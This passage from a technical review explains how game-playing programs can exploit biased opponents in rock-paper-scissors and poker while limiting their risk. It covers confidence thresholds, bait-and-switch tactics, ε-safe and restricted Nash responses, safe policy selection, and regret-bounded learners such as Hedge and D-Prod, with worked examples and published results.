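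Under the same rule, small biases in rock-paper-scissors look unattractive to exploit. Before always playing paper, a player has to be 80% sure of facing the half-rock opponent, or 99% sure if the suspected share of rock is only 34%. These figures assume that if the model is wrong, the opponent always plays scissors. Ganzfried and Sun consider this kind of assumption too conservative for a player who is fairly confident in its model. If the worst realistic alternative is an opponent who favours scissors as strongly as the half-rock opponent favours rock, the gain and the loss are both 0.25 and the threshold drops to 50%. *StratFormer*'s training also takes the possible gain into account, aiming for a pure best response only against clearly exploitable opponents and pulling play towards equilibrium against stronger ones.

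Mixing a best response with a safer strategy doesn't lower the confidence threshold. Li, Handina and colleagues (2024) work this out for matching pennies in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*. Suppose the player who wants to match expects heads, so it plays heads with probability λ and otherwise tosses a fair coin. On average, it earns λ per round if the opponent always plays heads and loses λ if the opponent always plays tails. Perfect knowledge would earn 1 per round, so the player falls short by 1 − λ in the first case and 1 + λ in the second. Li and colleagues prove that no strategy can reduce one shortfall without increasing the other. A smaller λ shrinks the possible gain and loss equally, so the player still needs to be more than 50% sure of heads. In more complex games, a player can find better compromises than this mixture.

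### Patterns planted on purpose

The opponent can also cause the player's mistake deliberately, by showing a habit, waiting for the player to exploit it, and then exploiting the player's response. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) treats this deception as a separate danger and credits its usual name, being "taught and exploited", to Sandholm's *Perspectives on multiagent learning* (2007).

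Collecting more data before acting doesn't show whether a preference for rock is real, because an opponent who is faking it produces the same record as one who really has it. The player can tell them apart only after starting to profit, because the opponent then loses points by keeping up the act. A long run of winnings is therefore some evidence that the preference is real.

A discussion before a 1999 contest for rock-paper-scissors programs contains a simple version of the trick. In the newsgroup thread that Billings (1999) opened with *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, Mark Zwicker suggested alternating between rock and paper for 50 rounds, losing all of them to a program that learns the pattern, and then winning more than 100 rounds by reversing it. Another participant, Lee Daniel Crocker, had written a program on this principle, which he called "bait and switch". If the pattern has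 rock in odd rounds and paper in even ones, it works like this:

| | Odd rounds | Even rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor learns to play | Paper | Scissors |
| Bait (loses) | Rock | Paper |
| After the reversal (wins) | Scissors | Rock |

The bait pays for itself if

points won after the reversal > points lost per round of bait × rounds of bait after the predictor catches on

Zwicker's bait loses a full point per round, so the baiter comes out ahead only if the predictor takes longer to abandon the pattern than it spent profiting from it. A predictor that keeps separate counts for odd and even rounds and best-responds to them switches sooner than that. After 50 rounds of bait, it changes its replies after 13 reversals in odd rounds and 13 in even rounds, so the baiter wins 26 rounds after losing nearly 50.

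A player who baits by playing rock half the time loses less, only 0.25 points per round on average once the other player answers with paper. After 40 such rounds the baiter has lost about 10 points, and it comes out ahead if the other player then takes more than ten rounds to react to constant scissors.

Jason Hutchens, another entrant, replied to Crocker that "some sort of entropic law" would make the bait lose more than it gained against a good opponent, because a good predictor would quickly exploit the bait and defend itself after the switch. David desJardins called this obviously wrong, arguing that if a program isn't playing randomly, some strategy must gain more against it than it loses. DesJardins is right about any deterministic program whose rule the opponent knows, since the opponent can then predict every move. But a baiter who doesn't know the rule has to guess how long the bait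 should last, and even if the baiter knows it, Hedge's guarantee limits the damage from any bait to an average of 47 points over 1,000 rounds.

A player who prefers to use a model can protect itself by tracking its own recent success. In the same thread, Andrew Prock suggested using the model while it is winning and otherwise playing at random. If the player switches permanently to uniform play once its score falls ten points below its peak since it began exploiting, it can lose no more than ten points on average to any bait. Against Zwicker's bait of 50 deliberately lost rounds, it would finish about 40 points ahead.

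Risking only what the player has already won is not safe either, as Ganzfried and Sandholm explain. A player who is $50 ahead after 50 rounds may have been lucky against an opponent who was playing an equilibrium strategy all along. If it then gambles the $50, it can lose money on average over the whole match. Even when both players choose uniformly at random in rock-paper-scissors, one of them is at least 18 points ahead after 500 rounds in more than a third of matches. Ganzfried and Sandholm later showed that a player can safely risk winnings that come from the opponent's mistakes rather than from luck.

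Withdrawing after losses can also be a mistake, because an opponent whose bias is real still has lucky runs. Against the real half-rock opponent, a player who always chooses paper falls ten points below their peak score only about once every 8,100 rounds on average, so a ten-point limit rarely causes a false alarm. With a five-point limit, a false alarm comes after about 230 rounds. The limit is much harder to set for weak biases. Against someone with the average student's slight preference for rock, even the ten-point limit causes a false alarm after about 250 rounds, when the player has earned only about ten points.

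## Exploiting a bias within a fixed risk limit

A player who retreats after losing ten points has already lost them, and may only have been unlucky. It can instead limit the damage in advance by ruling out any strategy that could lose too much. McCracken and Bowling call a strategy ε-safe if it satisfies

average payoff against every opponent move ≥ value of the game − ε

which means that its exploitability is at most ε. Only equilibrium strategies are 0-safe, while every strategy in rock-paper-scissors is 1-safe. The player chooses ε and then uses its opponent model to find the ε-safe strategy that would earn the most if the model were right. If the model is wrong, the player still loses at most ε per round on average.

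### Getting the most from a given risk

Against the half-rock opponent, a player could keep rock at 1/3, raise paper to 1/3 + ε and lower scissors to 1/3 − ε. On average, this wins 2ε when the opponent plays rock and loses ε when the opponent plays paper or scissors, so it is ε-safe. Since the opponent plays rock half the time, the player gains

½ × 2ε − ¼ × ε − ¼ × ε = 0.5ε per round

A more obvious compromise is to play paper with probability ε and otherwise choose uniformly. This wins ε against rock, breaks even against paper and loses ε against scissors. The risk is the same, but the gain is only 0.25ε.

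The second strategy is worse because it adds paper by reducing rock and scissors equally. Scissors is the worst move against this opponent, whereas rock breaks even and protects the player if the opponent switches to scissors. Reducing only scissors earns more and keeps that protection. It also exposes the player to an expected loss of ε against paper, but the limit allows this.

The table shows the best strategy at several levels of risk.

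| Risk per round (ε) | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain per round | Gain from mixing uniform play with always paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 43% | 23% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.33 | 33% | 67% | 0% | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0.188 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Taking the first third of the risk gives the player two thirds of the possible gain. After that, the player no longer plays scissors and must replace rock with paper to gain more, which adds only 0.125 per unit of risk.

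If the alternative is an opponent who always plays scissors, the better mixtures with ε up to 1/3 gain half as much as they risk, so the player needs to be only 67% sure of the bias to use them, compared with 80% for always playing paper. Going beyond 1/3 is worthwhile only if the player is at least 89% sure.

### Restricted Nash responses

A computer can find the best ε-safe strategy for rock-paper-scissors almost instantly, but doing the same for poker is much harder. The two-player poker game that Johanson and colleagues studied has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, and they considered a direct search for ε-safe strategies infeasible even in games of moderate size. Their alternative, the restricted Nash response, uses existing methods for computing poker equilibria.

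Johanson and colleagues alter the game by adding a coin toss before each hand, the result of which the player doesn't see. With probability p, the opponent must follow the player's model of it for the whole hand. Otherwise it may play however it likes. The player's strategy in an equilibrium of this altered game is called a restricted Nash response. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy if p is 0 and a best response to the model if p is 1. In their example, someone who expects a new version of a known poker program to play 75% of hands as before would set p to 0.75.

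They prove that every restricted Nash response is also the best ε-safe strategy against the model, where ε is the response's own exploitability. When the opponent is free, it does as much damage as it can, so the player's average payoff in the altered game is

p × payoff against the model + (1 − p) × (value of the game − exploitability)

If another strategy earned more against the model with the same or lower exploitability, it would do better on the first part and no worse on the second, so the player would have chosen it instead.

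In rock-paper-scissors with the half-rock model, the response is to play uniformly when p is below 2/3, one third rock and two thirds paper when p is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper when p is above 8/9. These are the same 67% and 89% boundaries as before, because p acts as the player's confidence in the model. A player can't use p to select an ε between these steps, but in poker the steps are so small that varying p gives a nearly smooth curve.

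The curves that Johanson and colleagues measured for poker were highly concave, so a player could become much less exploitable by giving up a little profit. Li and Huang report the same in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game that researchers use for testing. Against an opponent who called far too often, a response with p at 0.5 and a perfect model of that opponent earned 46% as much as the best response and was 6% as exploitable.

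Johanson and colleagues built a restricted Nash response to each of the seven poker programs whose best responses had proved brittle. They chose p so that each response had an exploitability of about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. Winnings are also given in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

| Player | Against its intended opponent | Worst result against another program | Average over all eight |
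|---|---|---|---|
| Response to PsOpti4 | 85 | −23 | 43 |
| Response to PsOpti6 | 234 | −28 | 57 |
| Response to A60 | 582 | −45 | 78 |
| Response to A80 | 293 | −29 | 46 |
| Response to S1239 | 111 | −20 | 59 |
| Response to S1399 | 112 | −24 | 58 |
| Response to S2298 | 31 | −11 | 54 |
| CFR5 | – | 0 | 56 |

The best responses averaged between −148 and 3 over the same eight programs. The limit reduced winnings the most against the two weakest programs, A60 and A80, where the restricted responses won a little over a quarter of what the best responses had won. It hardly reduced winnings against the three S programs.

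Only four of the seven restricted responses averaged more than CFR5, the program close to equilibrium, so a player still needs to know something about the opponent before using one. But the player can be much less confident. If the opponent is either PsOpti4 or A80, using the restricted response to PsOpti4 requires 40% confidence that the opponent is PsOpti4, instead of 73%.

Johanson and colleagues also used restricted responses in the player that switched between four responses during a match. It chose among them with UCB1, a rule that favours the option with the best average result so far but gives a bonus to those it has tried less often. This time it lost to none of the four programs and won more from them on average than CFR5 did. It also won more than CFR5 did from BluffBot and Monash, two outside programs that had placed second and third in an event at a 2006 competition. Two opponents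 are a small sample, but they are the fairest part of the test because a player in a real contest rarely has a model of the exact program it faces.

### Trust that varies with the data

A single value of p applies the same confidence to every part of the model. In poker, a player sees an opponent's first decision in almost every hand but may see some later decisions only a few times in thousands of hands. This is why restricted responses built from too few games, or from games that left out some situations, could do worse than equilibrium play.

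Johanson and Bowling solve this with data-biased responses, which set a separate p for each decision according to how often the player has observed it. In one version, trust rises in a straight line from zero with no observations to a chosen maximum at ten. If the maximum is 0.9, three observations give a p of 0.27. Another version multiplies the maximum by

n / (n + s)

where n is the number of observations and s is a constant. With s at 1, three observations would give a p of 0.675. If the player has never observed a decision, p is zero and the player prepares for the worst reply there. It no longer has to guess that the opponent would call.

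Johanson and Bowling tested four versions against the same overly aggressive program as before. The version that trusted the model fully after one observation still overfitted to the model's errors, but the other three did not. With only 100 or 1,000 recorded games, the straight-line version gained very little, but it became only slightly more exploitable as long as the maximum was below 1. It could even make some use of games the opponent had played against itself, which had been worthless for restricted Nash responses.

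Data-biased responses have a weaker theoretical guarantee than restricted Nash responses. The proof that a restricted Nash response is the best ε-safe strategy against the model depends on one coin toss per hand, so it doesn't extend to data-biased responses. Johanson and Bowling justify the version with n / (n + s) differently. It gives the best guaranteed result for a player who is unsure what to believe about the opponent beforehand, if those prior beliefs carry no more weight than s observations at each decision.

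*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* (Wang, Boularias and colleagues, 2011) describes a player that uses data to maintain a set of strategies. With high probability, the set contains the opponent's real strategy and the player's average payoff stays above the value of the game. Wang and colleagues tried the method in rock-paper-scissors and on a table-tennis robot. The robot learned to choose a forehand, middle or backhand stance before a human served, which helped it return more balls. This kind of guarantee protects a player from errors caused by small samples, but if the opponent changes strategy, the new one may be outside the set.

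### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A limit of ε per round still allows losses to add up. With ε at 0.05, a player could lose 50 points on average over 1,000 rounds but would win only 25 from the half-rock opponent. Hedge could lose slightly less, and it wins at least 203 against the same opponent because it can play paper more often as the match goes on.

McCracken and Bowling therefore let ε change during the match. Their method, Safe Policy Selection, treats ε as the balance of an account and updates it after every round:

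new ε = old ε + average payoff of the player's mixture against the opponent's actual move − value of the game + a small allowance

The player's expected loss in each round is at most the current balance, so the balance never falls below zero. Its expected total loss over a match is therefore at most the sum of the allowances. In rock-paper-scissors, the allowance is 1 point in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on, which adds up to about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds.

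McCracken and Bowling tested Safe Policy Selection on 24 programs from the first international rock-paper-scissors programming competition, using each program's recommended move as the model's advice. The method significantly raised the total scores of 15 programs and didn't significantly lower any. In matches that a program had been losing, its average result rose to −3.7 points, and in matches it had been winning, the protection lowered its result by about 4.5 points. RussRocker4 had lost to the strongest entrant by 519 points, but with Safe Policy Selection it lost by 14. When McCracken and Bowling instead used Hedge to choose between each program's advice and random play, five of the stronger programs did significantly worse. Hedge can only mix the recommended move with uniform play, which is the less efficient compromise from the half-rock example.

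*Safe opponent exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2012) removed the allowance, so that the player never falls below the value of the game on average over the match. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that no method of exploitation could do this. Without an allowance, the account starts at zero, so the player must begin with an equilibrium strategy and can take risks only after the opponent has made a "gift", a mistake that loses the opponent points even against equilibrium play.

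For example, in rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that loses to the other three, the player's balance rises to 1 if the opponent uses the fourth move once. The player can choose paper in the next round even though the opponent might play scissors. If the opponent does play scissors, the balance returns to zero and the player goes back to uniform play, no worse off than when it began.

The player also has to decide how fast to use the balance. Suppose the opponent goes back to playing like the half-rock opponent after its one gift. If the player always chooses paper, it has a 50% chance of eventually using up its balance and having to wait for another gift. If it plays rock with probability one third and paper with probability two thirds, that chance falls to 24%, but it earns 0.167 per round instead of 0.25 while the balance lasts. One of Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms takes no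 risk until the balance covers the full risk of a best response.

Safe exploitation in this strict sense is possible only if the player has an equilibrium strategy to which the opponent's strategy is not a best response. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, every move is a best response to uniform play, so the opponent can't make a gift. A player who accepts no risk therefore can't exploit even the half-rock opponent, however long the match. McCracken and Bowling's allowance lets the player start deviating from uniform play.

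Gifts are different from past winnings, which may be only luck. Suppose a player plays uniformly at random in the first round and, if it wins, plays paper in the second. An opponent who knows this rule can play scissors whenever the player has won the first round, which happens a third of the time. On average, the player breaks even in the first round and loses a third of a point in the second. It risks only points it has already won, but when it loses the first round, it doesn't make up that loss on average in the second. Ganzfried and Sandholm's method avoids this problem because it records the average payoff of the player's mixture, so a lucky draw adds nothing to the total.

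The accounting is harder in poker because whether a call was a mistake depends on the opponent's cards. The algorithm that Jeary and Turrini describe in detail assumes that the player sees those cards after every hand.

### When nobody knows the exact equilibrium

All of these methods measure risk relative to the value of the game, and Ganzfried and Sandholm's methods also require an exact equilibrium strategy. Ge and colleagues object that this standard is too strict for large games, where computing an exact equilibrium is impractical and every available strategy is somewhat exploitable. If a player can't meet the standard even without trying to exploit its opponent, it has little reason to insist on the standard when it has a chance to exploit one.

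Under a proposed standard called "adaptation safety", a player starts with a strategy prepared in advance, called the blueprint, and may switch to any strategy that is no more exploitable. For example, suppose a rock-paper-scissors blueprint plays rock 25%, paper 50% and scissors 25% of the time, which gives it an exploitability of 0.25. Against an opponent who always plays scissors, it loses an average of 0.25 per round. Switching to 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors wins an average of 0.25 per round with the same exploitability. Playing about 58% rock, 8% paper and 33% scissors raises the average win to 0.5 and stays within the same limit.

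Jeary and Turrini had made a similar change a year earlier. They measured gifts against the worst-case payoff of the player's starting strategy instead of the value of the game, so that a player with only an approximate equilibrium can still build up a balance.

Both definitions are practical, but they guarantee only that the new strategy protects the player at least as well as the blueprint does. The worse the blueprint, the more strategies qualify. If the blueprint is to play rock every time in rock-paper-scissors, every strategy counts as adaptation-safe. The definition is useful when the blueprint is already close to equilibrium, as in modern poker programs.

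Ge and colleagues built a method called OX-Search on this idea. During a hand, it estimates which cards the opponent is likely to hold and recomputes the strategy for the rest of the hand. The new strategy is meant to improve the player's worst-case result against those likely holdings, but it must not let the opponent do better with any holding than against the blueprint. A wrong estimate can therefore reduce the improvement but can't make the player more exploitable.

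In tests on Leduc hold'em and a larger poker game, OX-Search was consistently less exploitable than its blueprint, even when the estimates were poor. A version of restricted Nash responses that also recomputed its strategy during the hand became more exploitable as the errors in the estimates grew, though in Leduc it earned more than OX-Search when the errors were small. OX-Search uses only what the opponent has done so far in the hand and assumes perfect play from then on, so it doesn't try to exploit mistakes the opponent is likely to make later.

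### Checking each strategy before playing it

Li and Huang's method, published in July 2026, doesn't rely on the way a strategy was built to keep it safe. It computes the exact exploitability of each strategy before playing it and rejects any that exceed a fixed budget. The method has five steps:

1. Group similar decisions together and count how often the opponent takes each action.
2. Look for actions whose frequency is clearly different from equilibrium play, using a test that keeps the chance of any false alarm during the match below 5%.
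3. Build a cautious model that assumes the smallest difference consistent with the data.
4. Compute a restricted response to the model for some value of p.
5. Work out how much the most damaging opponent could win from this response. If the result is within the budget, play the response, and otherwise try a lower p.

The last step doesn't use the model, so a mistake in the model can reduce the player's profit but not their safety. The limit also holds against an opponent who adapts and knows the player's strategy.

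Li and Huang tested the method on 24 scripted opponents in Leduc. Half of them made one or two serious blunders, and the other half made small errors everywhere. Each match lasted 800 hands, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. The table shows the average gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Gain in chips per hand | Highest exploitability of any strategy played |
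|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing rule | 0.034 | Not measured |
| Half best response, half equilibrium play | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The all-or-nothing rule tested a suspected weakness in 10% of hands and switched to a full best response only after these trials proved profitable. Li and Huang's method gained 6.2 times as much, but the rule was a weak baseline because it never gathered enough evidence to switch against any of the 12 opponents who made small errors. The method gained only 8% more than the fixed restricted response, which is a stronger baseline. The method's main advantage is that it enforces the budget. The fixed response only happened to stay within the budget, and in a smaller test, a fixed response with p at 0.7 exceeded it by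 65%.

The half-and-half mixture earned slightly more than the new method but exceeded the risk limit 13.6-fold. In the half-rock example, mixing in a best response was only half as efficient as the best ε-safe strategy. The loss of efficiency is much larger in poker because a best response to a near-equilibrium opponent can give up protection at many decisions for tiny expected gains, and the mixture takes on half of that exposure.

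Li and Huang also audited 36,000 hands in Leduc, a larger version of Leduc, and Liar's Dice, against opponents designed to defeat the method. No hand broke the limit, as expected from the proof, so the audit mainly confirms that the program works as intended. One of these opponents showed a false weakness and then switched to a best response. In Leduc, it won an average of 0.009 chips per hand from the new method and 1.25 from the same method without a budget.

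The method has two main limits. First, finding the exact worst case requires searching the whole game. This takes about three milliseconds in Leduc, where a player can face only 288 distinguishable situations, but a full-sized poker game is far too large to search. Second, confirming a weakness is slow. Detecting that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10% requires about 1,000 observations of that kind of decision, and an 800-hand match provides only tens. The method acted against one of the 12 opponents with small errors within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000.

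Rare blunders can be just as hard to confirm. In the larger version of Leduc, three opponents made mistakes worth at least 1.3 chips per hand to a best response. The method won nothing extra from them in 800 hands because the situations where they blundered came up too rarely.

### Learning about cards the opponent never shows

More hands don't always solve the problem, because a poker player who folds doesn't show any cards. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) proves that the usual way of estimating how an opponent plays each type of hand can converge to the wrong answer as the data grow. That method uses only hands in which the opponent's cards were shown, so it leaves out every hand the opponent folded.

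Suppose an opponent faces 1,000 bets, half with strong cards and half with weak ones, and folds 400 times. It might have played sensibly and folded 400 weak hands, or played badly and folded 300 strong hands and 100 weak ones. If the player ends some of the remaining hands early by folding or by forcing the opponent out, the player may never find out which opponent it is facing.

The player can solve this by staying in until the cards are shown. If the 600 hands that the opponent didn't fold turn out to be 200 strong and 400 weak, the opponent must have folded 300 strong hands and 100 weak ones. Playing on like this can be expensive, so Guo allows only strategies that keep the player's worst-case average within a fixed budget of its safe starting strategy. The number of hands needed is roughly proportional to

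1 / (how often safe play can reach the decision × how often the opponent then plays on × margin of error²)

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many hands. If the starting strategy never reaches the decision, halving a small risk budget doubles the number of hands needed.

Guo tested this in a simulated poker game limited to the last two betting rounds, against an opponent who folded too often in the final round. The risk limit was large, at half a chip per hand. After a million hands, a player who relied only on the opponent's visible actions could guarantee a gain of 0.485 chips per hand over its starting strategy. A player who used some of its million hands to see the opponent's cards could guarantee 0.692, and actually gained 0.810, close to the maximum of 0.828 for that risk limit. With a limit of 0.1, the guaranteed gains were 0.174 and 0.271.

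The estimates are valid only if the opponent keeps the same strategy throughout those million hands. If the opponent changes strategy, the player may choose a response that earns nothing extra, but the player's average loss still can't exceed the budget.

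## Guaranteeing both low regret and almost no loss

Uniform play wins nothing from the half-rock opponent, while Hedge wins a lot from it but may lose an amount of order √T to a better opponent. Müller and colleagues ask whether a player can keep its average loss below a constant, however long the match lasts, and still win an amount of order T from a weak opponent.

### Why slowing Hedge down is not enough

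Hedge loses a little to the player who repeats rock, paper, scissors because it shifts probability towards whichever action has just scored. Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues (2008), in *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average*, use a similar two-action example to show that an ordinary no-regret learner loses about 1/√T with each such mistake, or about √T over T rounds.

A lower learning rate makes these mistakes smaller. In rock-paper-scissors, Hedge starts from uniform play, so the first term of its regret bound disappears when the comparison is with uniform play. It can therefore lose at most ηT/2 points over T rounds, where η is the learning rate. Over 1,000 rounds at the usual rate of 0.047, that is 23 points, half the general bound. A rate of 0.002 lowers the limit to one point.

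Against the half-rock opponent, this slow version of Hedge still collects about 41 of the 250 points available in a 1,000-round match, and by the end it plays paper 51% of the time. A longer match needs an even lower learning rate to keep the loss limit at one point, so Hedge collects about 16% of the available points however long the match is. Its winnings and its regret both grow in proportion to T, so it is no longer a no-regret learner.

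Even-Dar and colleagues prove that this trade-off affects every rule that chooses between two actions using only the difference between their past totals. For any such rule, the worst-case regret against the best action multiplied by the worst-case loss against the average of the actions is at least of order T.

### Phased Aggression

Phased Aggression combines a safe strategy with any learner whose regret is at most R. The player becomes bolder only after the safe strategy has proved poor. The method assumes that the player sees what every action would have earned.

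1. Give the learner a weight of 1/R and the safe strategy the rest.
2. Play this mixture until the best fixed action is 2R points ahead of the safe strategy, counting from the start of the phase.
3. Restart the learner from scratch, double its weight and begin a new phase.
4. Once doubling would take the weight to 1 or more, use the learner alone for the rest of the match.

Suppose the learner has weight w. It can fall at most R points behind the safe strategy during a phase, so the player can lose at most wR. This limit is 1 point in the first phase, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and so on.

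A phase ends only when the best action is 2R points ahead of the safe strategy. The learner is within R points of the best action, so it is then at least R points ahead of the safe strategy, and the player has gained at least wR points. The player therefore gains at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 points by completing the first three phases, and risks 8 in the fourth. In every phase, the gains from earlier phases cover all but one point of the amount at risk.

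In a 1,000-round match of rock-paper-scissors, with Hedge as the learner and uniform play as the safe strategy, R is 47.

| Phase | Weight on Hedge | Least gained in earlier phases | Most it can lose in this phase | Worst total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 4% | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 9% | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 4 | 17% | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| 5 | 34% | 15 | 16 | −1 |
| 6 | 68% | 31 | 32 | −1 |
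| 7 | 100% | 63 | 47 | 16 |

The player's regret is at most about 2R in each phase, and there are only about log₂ R phases, so the total is at most

2R × (log₂ R + 1)

For large T, this is only slightly worse than Hedge's bound. But for 1,000 rounds it is 614 points, more than the 250 that always playing paper would win. The theorem doesn't guarantee a profit from the half-rock opponent until the match is about 9,400 rounds long, compared with 35 rounds for Hedge.

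The method is slow. Against the half-rock opponent, paper takes about 375 rounds to get 94 points ahead of uniform play, so a 1,000-round match ends in the third phase. Hedge's weight is still 9% at that point, and the player has won about 8 points.

### A faster method

Even-Dar and colleagues also give a method without restarts, called D-Prod. It treats the safe strategy as an extra expert, starts with nearly all the weight on it, and updates the weight of every other action by

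new weight = old weight × [1 + η × (action's payoff − safe strategy's payoff)]

The safe strategy's weight never changes, so the total weight can't fall below it. The total can grow only as fast as the player's lead over the safe strategy allows, so if the player fell too far behind, the total would have to drop below that minimum. With the paper's settings for 1,000 rounds, η is 0.033, the safe strategy starts with 96.7% of the weight, and the player can lose at most 1.02 points.

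The next table compares average winnings from the half-rock opponent, with each rule tuned to the length of the match.

| Rule | Most it can lose over 1,000 rounds | Wins over 1,000 rounds | Wins over 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform play | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phased Aggression | 1 | 8 | 17,100 |
| Slow Hedge | 1 | 41 | 4,100 |
| D-Prod | 1 | 107 | 22,900 |
| Hedge | 23 | 220 | 24,800 |
| Always paper | 1,000 | 250 | 25,000 |

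In the shorter match, a player who switches from Hedge to D-Prod gives up about half of their winnings to remove nearly all of the risk. Over 100,000 rounds, the player gives up less than a tenth of their winnings for the same protection.

Even-Dar and colleagues prove that any rule whose regret is of order √T must sometimes do worse than the average of the actions by an amount of order √T. To keep this loss below a constant, a player has to accept regret that grows slightly faster than √T, which is why their bounds contain an extra logarithm.

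These results concern learning in general. Müller and colleagues point out that the results directly answer the question about games when the player sees what every action would have earned. They know of no earlier work that made this connection.

### When the player sees only its own payoff

In many games, the player learns only what its own action earned. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) shows that if the safe strategy is a single action, keeping losses relative to it below a constant then forces much higher worst-case regret against the other actions than if the player saw every action's payoff.

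Suppose the only alternative to the safe action pays, on average, either ε more or ε less, where ε is small. If it is worse, each trial loses ε on average, so a player willing to lose B points in total can try it at most B/ε times. Because payoffs are random, the player needs about 1/ε² trials to find out which action is better. When ε is smaller than 1/B, this is more than B/ε, so the player has to stay with the safe action and may miss a gain of nearly 1/B per round, or nearly T/B over a match of T rounds.

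Lattimore proves that with K actions over T rounds, a regret of at most B against one action forces a regret of at least order TK/B against some other. In a match of 10,000 rounds with two actions, ignoring constant factors, a player can keep its regret against both at about 100. Reducing one to 10 raises the other to 1,000, and reducing it to 1 raises the other to 10,000, which is as bad as never learning. A player that sees every action's payoff doesn't face this problem, because it can observe the alternative without playing it.

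In *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026) obtain regret that grows only logarithmically in T in this setting, but they measure it against the single action with the best worst-case payoff. That standard is weak in rock-paper-scissors, where any single action can lose every round.

Müller and colleagues get around Lattimore's result by using a safe strategy that plays every action with probability at least δ, so the player explores the alternatives while playing safely. In rock-paper-scissors, uniform play has a δ of 1/3.

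Their algorithm is Phased Aggression with estimated payoffs. It first converts each result into a cost of 0 for a win, ½ for a tie and 1 for a loss. After each round, it divides the cost of the chosen action by the probability of having chosen it, and records zero for the other actions. For example, if a player had a 1/3 chance of choosing paper, chose it and lost, the estimated cost of paper for that round is 3. A single estimate can be far off, but the estimates are right on average, because the player records 3 only a third of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to the true cost of 1.

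Rarely chosen actions would normally produce enormous estimates and upset the accounting. Here the safe strategy keeps at least half of the weight until the last phase, so no action's probability falls below δ/2 and no estimate exceeds 2/δ, or 6 in rock-paper-scissors. With the estimates limited in this way, the argument about phases works as before. On the 0-to-1 scale, the theorem guarantees

expected loss compared with the safe strategy ≤ 1

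regret = order of √T / δ, apart from logarithmic factors

Müller and colleagues also prove that a player with a constant loss limit can't always keep regret below order √(T/δ). If the safe strategy plays some action only a fraction δ of the time, the player sees it about δT times, too few to detect an advantage smaller than about 1/√(δT). Missing that advantage in every round adds about √(T/δ) to the regret. The gap between the upper and lower bounds is only a factor of √3 in rock-paper-scissors, but it is a factor of ten when δ is 1/100. Müller and colleagues close this gap, up to logarithmic factors, when each action's losses come from a fixed distribution.

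The constants are large even when δ is 1/3. Over 1,000 rounds, R is 3 × √(2,000 × ln 3), or 141. The learner starts with a weight of 0.7%, and the first phase lasts until the best action is ahead by 281 units of loss, or 562 points on the usual scale from −1 to 1. Against the half-rock opponent, the best action would take about 2,250 rounds to build that lead. The player therefore wins less than two points from this opponent in a 1,000-round match, while the guarantee allows it to lose up to two against others. It would reach the final phase only in matches of more than about 700,000 rounds.

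A player who knows the rules of rock-paper-scissors doesn't need this version, because they can work out the opponent's move from a win, tie or loss. The method is more useful when the payoffs are unknown, or in poker, where a player never sees how the opponent would have acted in situations that didn't arise. But in a game with several decisions in a row, δ is the probability that the player's own choices lead to a particular action. If a player makes five decisions and chooses among three options with equal probability each time, δ is 1/243, which makes the regret bound larger.

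### Results in Kuhn poker

Müller and colleagues tested the poker version of their algorithm in 1,000-hand matches of Kuhn poker, which is played with a jack, a queen and a king, and averaged the results over five runs. The equilibrium strategy never uses some actions, so δ would be zero. They removed those actions, which raised δ to 1/3, but the algorithm could then compete only with strategies that use the remaining actions.

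An ordinary no-regret learner lost a significant amount both to equilibrium play and to the new algorithm. The new algorithm didn't lose to either of the others. All three also faced opponents who made mistakes:

| Opponent | Ordinary no-regret learner | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Plays the equilibrium strategy but always bets with a jack | Loses at first, then wins steadily | Stays level with equilibrium play, then wins at the same rate as the learner |
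| Bets or calls only with a king or queen | Loses at first, then wins steadily | Stays level with equilibrium play, then wins at the same rate as the learner |
| Bets or calls only with a king | Wins from the start | Starts winning later, at a similar rate |
| Plays uniformly in 5% of hands, otherwise equilibrium | Loses throughout | Wins slightly more than equilibrium play |
| Plays uniformly in 50% of hands, otherwise equilibrium | Overtakes the new algorithm | Wins slightly more than equilibrium play |

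Equilibrium play won nothing from the first and third opponents. In the last row, the ordinary learner did better than the learner with actions removed, because it used actions that the equilibrium strategy avoids.

These results are encouraging, but they probably don't test the theorem. With the theorem's settings, the algorithm should stay in its first phase for all 1,000 hands, because the safe strategy could hardly fall far enough behind in that time to end that phase. The algorithm's sudden improvement against several opponents suggests that the experiments used a lower threshold.

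### Whether the dilemma is gone

In a long match against an opponent who consistently favors certain moves, a player largely doesn't have to choose between equilibrium play and no-regret learning. The player can win nearly as much as the learner while limiting the expected loss to about one point. Even uniform play has a standard deviation of 26 points over 1,000 rounds, however, so a player with this guarantee can still easily finish a single match 20 or 30 points down.

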